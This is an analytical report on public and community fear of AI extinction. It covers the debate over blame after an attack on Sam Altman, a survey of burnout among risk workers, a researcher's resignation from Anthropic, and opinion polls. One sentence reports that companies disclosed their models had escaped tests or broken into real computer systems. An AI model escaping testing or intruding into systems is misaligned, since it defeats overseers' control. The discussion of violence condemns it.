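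The first objection is the most difficult for Yudkowsky. He concedes that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would gain "slightly more time", and someone who thinks the whole future is at stake may value even a little time highly. The futility argument therefore works only if violence also does harm that outweighs any delay, such as turning the public and politicians against regulation, or if killing is wrong whatever it achieves. Yudkowsky believes both. When people asked whether he would approve of terrorism that worked, he said no and pointed them to an older essay on why humans should not let ends justify means. Some readers were still uneasy that he had written so much more about whether violence would succeed than about whether it was evil.

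Yudkowsky wrote that, according to statistics, nonviolent movements succeed more often. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who had reviewed research on protests was more cautious. In a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments, Orazani and colleagues found that reading about nonviolent protest raised people's support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. This suggests that violence wins no sympathy, but it is weak evidence that violence loses any. Another commenter objected that such experiments don't measure violent groups' power to intimidate people. Raising readers' support for a cause is also very different from changing policy, and attempted murder is more shocking than most violent protests.

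### The argument over blame

Commentators blamed several different groups. Fortune (2026) listed Stop AI, journalists who had criticized Altman, and Altman himself, for stoking fear about AI.

Weiss-Blatt, the critic of AI alarm, told Goldman that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She thought apocalyptic talk could radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when the speaker never calls for violence. Her example was a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, urges activists to see how little time may be left. Elmore replied that the group had always forbidden violence and that she was being smeared. She was traveling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration when the attack happened.

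Some opponents of AI regulation went further and said that anyone who really believed the forecasts would be violent. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the rationalists' concern, collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One poster called believers who reject violence cowards. Another wrote that attacking Altman was either completely insane or totally sensible, and that people had to choose. Mowshowitz saw this as a trap, because activists who supported violence would be dangerous and those who opposed it would seem insincere. Soares answered, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

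Soares's reply refutes the claim that the forecast logically requires violence, but it is less effective against Weiss-Blatt's psychological claim. A frightened person may draw a conclusion that the speaker would reject, so speakers have some reason to be careful. But the risk of misunderstanding doesn't show that the forecast is false, and people can't prepare for a catastrophe if nobody is allowed to warn them about it. A general rule against warning of extinction would also have barred Altman from signing the 2023 statement on AI risk.

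Mowshowitz proposed a narrower rule. He thought people who believe that building superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, because it is a claim about cause and effect. But he thought they should stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and should not describe violence as the inevitable result of leaving the companies alone. He accepted that PauseAI was not responsible for everyone who posted on its server, but thought it still needed to take its own language more seriously. His rule is sensible, since a speaker can leave out the accusation of murder without changing the forecast. Nobody has tested whether following it would make an attack less likely, and a listener who believes that a company is about to kill their family can probably conclude without being told that its developers are murderers.

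Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that want regulation like groups that want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about the new machines. He thought that dismissing concerns about AI could likewise feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

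### What one case can show

If the document is his, Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction probably helped determine whom he attacked. It is harder to establish whether the fear made him violent. If he was psychotic, AI may have supplied the content of his delusions without causing them, as may have happened to Jessica Taylor. Without AI, he might have fixated on something else or harmed nobody. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody knows how much PauseAI's language influenced Moreno-Gama and how much he sought out the group because of what he already believed.

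The belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence. The 7 percent of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction would be roughly 18 million adults. Even if a hundred of them became attackers, that would be about one in 180,000. Research on other movements has found the same pattern. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinions and radical action as separate problems, because most people with radical opinions never act on them.

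But a belief can be a poor predictor of violence and still raise the risk. Suppose one in 20 million people would commit such an attack anyway, and fearing extinction doubles the chance to one in 10 million. Among 18 million believers, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.9 to 1.8. The probability of seeing exactly one would be about 37 percent without the effect and 30 percent with it, so a single attack would be weak evidence either way. These rates are invented, but real ones would present the same difficulty. To detect an effect, researchers would need many cases and a comparison with equally troubled people who had never heard the forecasts.

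PauseAI's claim that peaceful movements reduce the danger is just as hard to test. The group argues that without such movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, also wanted to "give people something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama had access to both groups, and moderators in both told him they would not tolerate talk of violence. That didn't prevent the attack, if he carried it out, but he had never taken part in the groups' peaceful work either. If a protest or a meeting with a member of Congress did dissuade someone from violence, no criminal complaint would record it.

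## A 2026 survey of mental strain among people who work on large risks

Hardly anyone who fears AI turns to violence, but many people who work to prevent a catastrophe find the work a strain. Spencer Greenberg described a small survey on the subject in an interview, recorded in June 2026, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their careers. Greenberg runs Clearer Thinking, a website of self-improvement tools, and his team carried out the survey. (He was also promoting *The 12 Levers*, his new book of psychological techniques.)

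Some questions were optional and some people did not finish the survey, so about 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
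| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six difficulties from the list. About 52 percent said these harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg reported that very few people seemed to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression. A person can be unhappy for years, thinking about work at bedtime and feeling guilty every weekend, without having either disorder.

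### Who took the survey

Greenberg's respondents included people who work on animal welfare or on building the effective altruism community, so the results don't describe AI safety workers alone. When Clearer Thinking invited people to take part, it also mentioned climate change and global health, and it welcomed people who had left such work. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used the results as evidence about the AI safety field, but acknowledged in a footnote that the sample was broader and that they had only assumed the AI safety workers were similar.

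Greenberg gave no breakdown by field, so the totals show very little about AI safety workers. If 80 people answered the question about anxiety, about 43 of them reported it. If half of the 80 worked on AI safety, the number of anxious people among those 40 could be as low as three, with everyone in the other fields anxious, or as high as 40. The rate among AI safety workers could therefore be anything from 8 to 100 percent.

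The respondents were also volunteers, and the invitation described a survey about the psychological challenges of high-impact work, which gave people with such challenges more reason to respond. If 30 percent of the workforce were burned out, and burned-out people were three times as likely as the others to respond, 56 percent of respondents would report burnout. The bias could also go the other way, because exhausted people may ignore optional surveys. Rodriguez (2026), the host of the episode, puts the sample at about 80. With a sample that small, chance alone could shift most of the percentages by about ten points in either direction, so burnout's slight lead over guilt may be due to chance.

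### From excitement to constant alarm

Before the interview, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Patients often start with a kind of high, because they have learned about a danger that most people ignore and gained a purpose and a community. Rodriguez had felt this herself, and had found the ideas as absorbing as good science fiction. Greenberg thought this high was common in many other subjects, because people like to feel that they have special knowledge on which the fate of the world depends.

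After a while, many patients enter a constant, low-level state of emergency. Alarm prepares the body for a short burst of drastic action, but the threat of extinction doesn't go away, so they stay alarmed. They check news sites and social media compulsively and feel that they can't slow down. Some alternate between frantic work and collapse. Others eventually conclude that humanity is doomed and that nothing they do matters.

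Greenberg explained the compulsive checking by describing a friend who flies regularly but is still afraid of flying. Repeated safe flights haven't cured the fear because the friend studies the weather reports before each trip and cancels if the forecast looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who constantly check the weather. Someone who reads every announcement about AI may likewise feel safe only while watching. Greenberg guessed that at least 97 percent of the time, a worrying article only reminds its reader of a danger they already knew about. He suggested relying on a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. He subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day.

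Rodriguez anticipated that people might object to the comparison because flying is safe and AI may not be. She answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. This is true of most readers, but less true of someone whose job is to test new models or advise a government about them. Greenberg accepted that such people have more to keep up with.

Therapists had noticed much of this years earlier. In 2023 Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety, published sketches of six typical cases on LessWrong. One man constantly checks what AI safety influencers are posting on Twitter and has nobody nearby to discuss AI safety with. Another expects AI either to end humanity or to cure aging without his help, so he quits his job at a company that fights aging and wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth. A student thinks about AI safety all the time until he burns out.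 A recent graduate applies to several organizations in the field, gets only rejections, and takes an ordinary job to pay his bills.

A reader asked whether these problems were specific to AI safety. Ivanov said they were not, but were far more common among his clients in the field than among his other clients. His comparison is useful because he saw both groups himself as their therapist. But he sees only people who want help, and those who work on AI safety may have chosen him because AI troubled them.

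### Why weighing the evidence may not help

In cognitive behavioral therapy, a therapist often asks an anxious client to list the evidence for and against a frightening thought. For example, a client whose friend hasn't answered a text may fear that the friend no longer likes them. Making the list often helps because it leads the client to a more realistic view.

Greenberg thinks this is the wrong exercise for someone who fears a catastrophe from AI. Such a person has usually thought about the evidence for a long time and decided that the danger is real. If the therapist asks them to consider it again, they will probably reach the same conclusion and may feel that the therapist thinks they are irrational. In another of Ivanov's sketches, a client in this situation becomes more anxious because she feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her.

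Greenberg suggested a different exercise, which he learned from David Burns, who helped popularize cognitive behavioral therapy. The client imagines a dial that controls how much fear they feel and decides where to set it. Rodriguez had been inclined to think her fear was in proportion to the danger, but when Greenberg asked about the dial, she said she would turn it far down, though not to zero. The client and therapist don't have to agree on the danger, because the exercise is about whether the fear is useful. Two people with P(doom)s of 5 percent and 95 percent could choose the same setting.

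Weighing the evidence may still help with other thoughts that make the work harder to bear. Rodriguez traced some of her guilt to a feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Thinking about it realistically, she concluded that a few extra hours of work in a week would not decide whether the world was saved. A client can examine a belief like hers, or the belief that everyone else in the field is more talented, without first settling what AI will do.

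Therapists can also start with behavior. In behavioral activation, an effective treatment for depression, clients list activities they used to enjoy and predict how much they will enjoy each one now. They then do the activities and usually enjoy them more than they predicted. Greenberg connected this to his survey, in which people reported that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem that worried them. A couple of respondents complained that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health.

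If action relieves fear, some of the most distressed people may be those with no way to act. A survey of people who work on these problems would mostly miss them. One reader of Ivanov's post learned about the danger only after having a second child. The reader saw no way to protect the children and felt responsible for whatever they might suffer.

### Is it the subject or the job?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the survey led to a disagreement about what causes the strain. Kelly Bene, a commenter who doesn't work in AI safety, thought the importance of the work was partly to blame but that this was also a flattering explanation. Bene's more ordinary explanation was that people in the field work long hours, compete for status and don't know whether they will have a job next year, much like people early in academic careers. Bene had used GPT to look for comparable figures.

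| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% reported it | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry about work | 17% had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% were depressed or hopeless | 24% had clinically significant symptoms |
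| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

Few of the figures measure the same thing, although they look similar. Worries about work are much more common than clinically significant symptoms of anxiety, so the 54 and 17 percent figures can't show which group is more anxious. A student can also rank work–life balance as a major concern and still be able to stop thinking about work in the evening.

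The academic figures for depression and anxiety come from a meta-analysis of studies of PhD students. The anxiety figure is based on nine studies of 15,626 students, which Kelly Bene described as the meta-analysis's whole sample. The depression figure is based on 16 studies of 23,469 students. The range of statistical uncertainty is 18 to 31 percent for depression and 12 to 23 percent for anxiety, and individual studies varied much more than that. According to the meta-analysis, screening questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. On that basis, perhaps 12 percent of PhD students would be diagnosed with depression if they all saw a clinician.

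Members of the community have misread these numbers before. In an earlier discussion on LessWrong, one member claimed that 30 to 40 percent of graduate students at top universities had clinically diagnosed depression or anxiety, and guessed that the community's rate was about the same or slightly lower. Another member pointed out that the studies measured symptoms, not diagnoses, and tended to overcount cases. The first member then thought the community might be doing somewhat worse than graduate students.

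Another commenter accepted that the rates were similar but drew the opposite conclusion to Kelly Bene's. This person argued that academics suffer from low pay, insecure jobs and an oversupply of PhDs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the cause is probably the burden of thinking about catastrophe.

Kelly Bene replied that newcomers to AI safety do face most of those pressures. By one estimate, self-described AI safety organizations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, though this is probably an undercount. People who run training programs expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, and many fellowships last only a few months. MATS, one of the best-known programs, accepted about 15 percent of applicants around 2024 and 4 to 7 percent more recently. When MATS followed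 up with 18 fellows five months after their extended fellowships, three were unemployed and about three worked at established organizations.

This is a good answer to the claim that jobs in AI safety are secure, although 18 people are too few to give a reliable unemployment rate. It also helps explain why leaders complain of a talent shortage while applicants can't find work. Employers told MATS they mostly wanted senior people who need little supervision.

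But insecure jobs and the burden of the subject partly overlap as explanations. So many people compete for these positions partly because they believe AI will decide humanity's future, and a rejection probably hurts more if the applicant believes this. A third commenter said that the same belief makes people hardworking and anxious, so the anxiety would be hard to remove without losing some of the motivation.

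Greenberg's results fit the ordinary explanation somewhat better. The most common complaints were ones that a lawyer or a junior doctor might make. Fear of death, the complaint most closely tied to extinction, was the least common of those he reported. But this is weak evidence, because the people in his sample who work on animal welfare have no particular reason to fear dying. He could strengthen it by publishing the results separately for each field.

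If insecure work causes most of the strain, longer contracts and better managers would help more than therapists who understand AI risk.

### Anxiety and depression in the wider community

A larger survey had more positive results. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reported how effective altruists thought the movement and its ideas had affected their mental health. About 37 percent said their mental health had improved, 36 percent said it was about the same, 14 percent said it was somewhat worse, and 3 percent said it was much worse.

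This is compatible with Greenberg's results, since someone can have six work-related difficulties and still be happier because they have friends and a purpose. The more involved people were, the more likely they were to report a change in either direction. But people harmed by the movement were more likely to have left before the survey. People are also poor judges of what affects their mood. One commenter expected most smokers to say that smoking was good for their mental health or made no difference, though it probably does harm.

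The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* takes these results as slight evidence that the movement is good or neutral for most people. Its writers, who work on the health of the community, knew of nobody who had compared effective altruists with people of similar age, gender, nationality and education. They added that conscientious people who hadn't found effective altruism might have become just as gloomy about climate change.

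Two surveys dealt specifically with mental illness, but neither gives a reliable rate. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* covers 303 effective altruists and warns against taking its estimates at face value. Mental disorders were so common among the respondents that some kind of selection must have occurred, but the data could not show whether people with disorders were more likely to join the movement or only more likely to answer the survey. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports a later survey with 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. The purpose of that survey was to learn about members who were struggling rather than to estimate how many there were.

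There is little recent information about the mental health of LessWrong readers. The 2016 survey of readers of the forum and its offshoots compared their rates of depression and anxiety disorders with those of the general population. The forum's 2022 survey asked about the probability of a global catastrophe, but *2022 Survey Results* contains no figures for anxiety or depression.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis relating members' anxiety or depression to their P(doom). The nearest substitute is Moss's analysis of the 2022 survey of effective altruists, which found no significant difference in mental health effects between people who focused on the long-term future and people who focused on present problems. But focusing on the long-term future is a poor proxy for expecting doom, because a person may think even a 2 percent risk of extinction deserves more attention than anything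 else. The survey is also four years old, and concern about AI has grown greatly since then. Readers of Astral Codex Ten may be a better group to study, since about 5,500 of them agreed to make their answers to the 2025 survey public.

### Therapy groups and other help

The best-documented program is the CBT Lab, an online course in cognitive behavioral therapy for effective altruists. More than 150 people took part in its first three rounds. Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week* explains how it works. Groups of five or six people meet for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks and follow a workbook designed for them. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the volunteers. The course takes about five hours a week in total, and participants pay what they can afford, even if that is nothing. The course also teaches mindfulness and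 acceptance, which may suit people who fear AI better than weighing the evidence for their fears.

Rethink Wellbeing reports that participants' well-being rose by 16 percent and their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by about 20 to 30 percent. Participants also reported being more productive, by the equivalent of about eight extra working hours a week. The organization says it has achieved these results three years in a row and that they are comparable to those of individual therapy.

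The announcement mentions no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the course. People tend to sign up for help when they feel worse than usual, and many would have felt better two months later anyway. Participants who didn't benefit from the course may also have been less likely to complete the final questionnaire. Repeating the course three times doesn't solve either problem, because both would recur each year. An easy improvement would be to randomly assign applicants to start now or three months later, and compare the two groups before the second one begins.

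The gain in working hours is also an odd measure of success for this group. Most of Greenberg's respondents had trouble switching off from work, and some might be healthier if they worked less.

In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say these had helped them most. Respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field and to get help at the first signs of burnout. But these answers come from people who were well enough to respond, and nobody assigned them to a particular kind of help.

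A shortage of help doesn't seem to be the main problem. One directory lists 80 therapists and coaches for effective altruists. A coach who had worked in the community for nearly five years had received only about a dozen inquiries from its members outside conferences, and couldn't explain why. An organizer of the CBT Lab, which was free at the time because of a grant, said the main obstacle was reaching people who might want it. Some people may think they don't deserve help, or feel guilty about spending five hours a week on themselves. Rethink Wellbeing ran a wider survey in early 2026 that could help explain this, and promised to publish the results.

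### How to separate cause from selection

Even a much larger survey like Greenberg's could not show whether work on AI risk makes people anxious or whether anxious people choose it. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's anxiety before they entered the field.

Fellowships would be good to study because far more people apply than can get in. Researchers could give every applicant a standard questionnaire about anxiety and depression before admission decisions, and again six, 12 and 24 months later. The program could choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery. Applicants chosen by lottery and those not chosen would have had much the same beliefs and personalities at the start, so a later difference in their mental health would have to come from what happened afterward.

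That difference would include the pain of rejection, which would make the work look healthier than it is. Researchers could estimate this effect by running the same lottery at an equally competitive fellowship in another subject, such as economics. If accepted applicants fared worse relative to rejected ones in AI safety than in economics, that would suggest something about AI safety itself was harmful. If the two fellowships also offered similar pay and contracts of the same length, insecure work would be an unlikely explanation.

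If 15 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other developed serious symptoms, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single fellowship is likely to have that many equally qualified applicants, but several programs could combine their data.

This would test the effect of the work but not of the belief, and researchers can't ethically persuade a random half of their volunteers that humanity is about to die. They could instead ask the same people every month for their P(doom), timelines and mood. If anxiety usually rose after a person's P(doom) went up, the forecast would be a plausible cause. If P(doom) usually rose after a bad month, the anxiety might be influencing the forecast. The release of an alarming new model could raise both, so the researchers would also need to compare people who had read the same news but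 drawn different conclusions.

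## Jacob Coxon's resignation and public anxiety, autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In his most widely shared line, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes that line with the rest of his posts.

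The rest of the thread doesn't fully support that line. Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, so they can hardly all have believed it. He thought that people at Anthropic did understand the danger, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had never seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to win would do later.

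Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about AI that improves itself. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying that current models might do a lot of damage by hacking but weren't intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

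Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but their forecasts differed. Coxon said it "could" happen by the end of the decade, about four years away, and gave no probability. Hubinger's forecast covered ten years, to 2036. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

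The Wall Street Journal described the aftermath in a profile of Coxon, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Within days the leaders of rival laboratories agreed it was time to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. President Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president.

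### Why this warning spread

On September 9, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's announcement had over 110 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 115 million later that day, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million by September 10. Earlier resignations drew far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post received 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell to Anthropic in February 2026 received about a million in two days. These figures come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which also treats each view as a separate account. One person can view a post many times, so the audience was smaller than the count, but Coxon's total was still roughly 25 times Leike's.

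Seniority can't explain the difference, because few people had heard of Coxon, while Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, has a Nobel Prize. But Coxon had helped build the models he was warning about, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made his warning harder to dismiss as advertising.

The agreement from inside the company probably mattered more. It is difficult for an employer to treat a resignation as one unhappy person's opinion when the head of alignment research endorses it the same day. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had said such things before. Axios suggests that outsiders heard the 10 percent figure differently from people inside the laboratories, where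 it can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. To outsiders it sounded like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

The warning also seemed more believable because, that summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests or broken into real computer systems.

Lichtenberg adds that the public had already turned against the industry. In early 2026, opposition to new data centers became a majority view for the first time, mostly before anyone had heard of Coxon. But Sharma resigned during that change, and few people noticed. Josh Marshall argues in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* that opposition to data centers and fear of extinction are distinct. People who are angry about their electricity bills may be readier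 to believe the worst of AI companies, but nobody has shown that this is why people shared Coxon's post.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. When people keep coming across a publicly expressed belief, they find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. Whether this process starts may depend on an accident, such as which large account shares a post first, so two nearly identical warnings can reach audiences of very different sizes. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Hinton or Sharma.

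Coxon also had help publicizing his resignation. By his own account, he made the decision to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they quickly spread his posts. Some of the organizations involved have funders with ties to effective altruism. Supporters of faster AI development called the affair a coordinated plot to win global rules that would favor the largest companies. The Journal's reporting shows that sympathizers publicized the resignation, but not that anyone planned it for him. Much the same network existed when Leike and Sharma resigned, so its support alone can't explain why his resignation reached more people than theirs.

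### The press turns to the rationalists

According to the Journal's profile, Coxon read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, as a schoolboy. After graduating from Cambridge in 2020, he joined a circle of London rationalists who wanted to remake the British government. He lived at Newspeak House, a residential college and event space for people interested in technology and politics. He said he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with the movement, such as polyamory and veganism. He also accepted the word "doomer", if it means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing".

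This history doesn't fit well with the idea that the community frightened him into resigning. He had read Bostrom before he met the London rationalists, and after meeting them he went to work on making AI more capable. When a friend argued that pretraining might be dangerous for the world, Coxon carried on. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI development if necessary. He told the Journal that he had since seen AI advance in mathematics much faster than he expected. His background may have taught him to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't explain why he left in September 2026 rather than three years earlier.

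In a post on Talking Points Memo, Marshall called the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and wrote that the number of people from these movements among those predicting doom gave him a lot of pause. But he also wrote that the absurdity of these ideas doesn't show that AI is fine. In a later post there, he noted that people from the three movements were everywhere among AI's developers as well as among those sounding the alarm. If so, membership does little to predict which side a person will take.

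Marshall was right to separate the origin of the belief from its truth, but the origin matters to a reader who can't judge the technical argument and has to rely on the people making it. Suppose researchers are twice as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. Three who became alarmed independently would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 1 percent to about 7.5 percent. If all three had taken the view from the same book and the same friends, their alarm would count as one piece of evidence, and the estimate would rise only to 2 percent.

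The researchers who spoke up in September were somewhere in between. Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had been on the same British mathematics olympiad team as Coxon and had left Anthropic in late August, so his support is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. But shared reading matters much less when the claim is about something a person has seen at work. Hubinger was in a position to know whether Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, regardless of what he had read when he was younger.

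### Polls on extinction before and after September

American pollsters had been asking about extinction for years before Coxon resigned. The earlier results in the table come from YouGov, Rethink Priorities, MarketingProfs, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The last two rows, from after the resignation, come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

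| Date | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| April 2023 | Extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Late 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
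| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Published September 30, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The last two rows may not reflect Coxon's effect, since the wording of a question can make an even larger difference. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were concerned about extinction in one poll, and 9 percent thought it at least moderately likely in another. The second question had a ten-year limit, and people can also be concerned about something they consider improbable because it would be terrible if it happened.

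None of these pollsters asked the same question about extinction both shortly before and shortly after the resignation. Quinnipiac did repeat a broader question. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is only weak evidence that the alarm changed few minds, because people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life.

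According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. A study by Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, so the gap may be recent or apply only to extinction.

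Before September, few voters treated the danger as urgent. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, but only about 2 percent thought so and also ranked AI among their two most important issues. Some of the others who expected extinction may have felt that they could do nothing about it or been thinking of a distant future. Agreeing with a frightening sentence in a survey is also easy. SmarterArticles points out that in the October 2025 poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

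The public's fear also differs somewhat from the rationalists'. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, the danger at the center of the community's main argument. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from September 16 to 18, also found more worry about misuse. Its respondents mostly wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

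### Other fears about AI

Many more Americans worry about several other effects of technology than about extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about misinformation and 83 percent about personal privacy. In June, Britain's national statistics office (ONS, 2026) asked people what harms they expected from AI in their own lives. About 81 percent mentioned difficulty telling whether news was fake, 77 percent the use of their data without consent and 63 percent cybercrime.

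Fear for jobs is harder to rank because people answer differently about themselves and about everyone else. In the late 2024 survey in which 36 percent were concerned about extinction, 72 percent were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI, so by that measure extinction was the more common fear. But in March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In May, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects.

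In articles about anxiety, journalists most often quoted a figure from the Pew Research Center. In its 2026 survey of more than 3,400 American adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Infobae reported this about a week after Coxon resigned, so Pew almost certainly finished its interviews before his resignation, and the increase must have had other causes. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) gives a steeper rise among people aged 18 to 29, from 29 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2026. Gallup (2026) likewise found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI during 2026, after their attitudes had improved for two years.

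These surveys record opinions more than distress. Pew's figure counts a person who is slightly more concerned than excited the same as one who can't sleep. When YouGov (2026) let Americans choose several words for their feelings about AI that spring, 54 percent chose "cautious" and 47 percent "concerned", both fairly mild words. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) is closer to the subject, reporting that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. But the survey comes from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and has an interest in a high number. It also covers every kind of anxiety about AI.

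### What therapists heard

In the weeks after the resignation, several news organizations asked therapists whether AI was upsetting their clients. The New York Times spoke to therapists around the country for an article that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic as *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*. Candice Thompson, who has practiced for more than 17 years and mostly treats technology workers in Silicon Valley, said that talking about AI had become a normal part of her working day. Her clients worried about their careers and the future of humanity. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes her as saying she had "never seen an existential threat like this".

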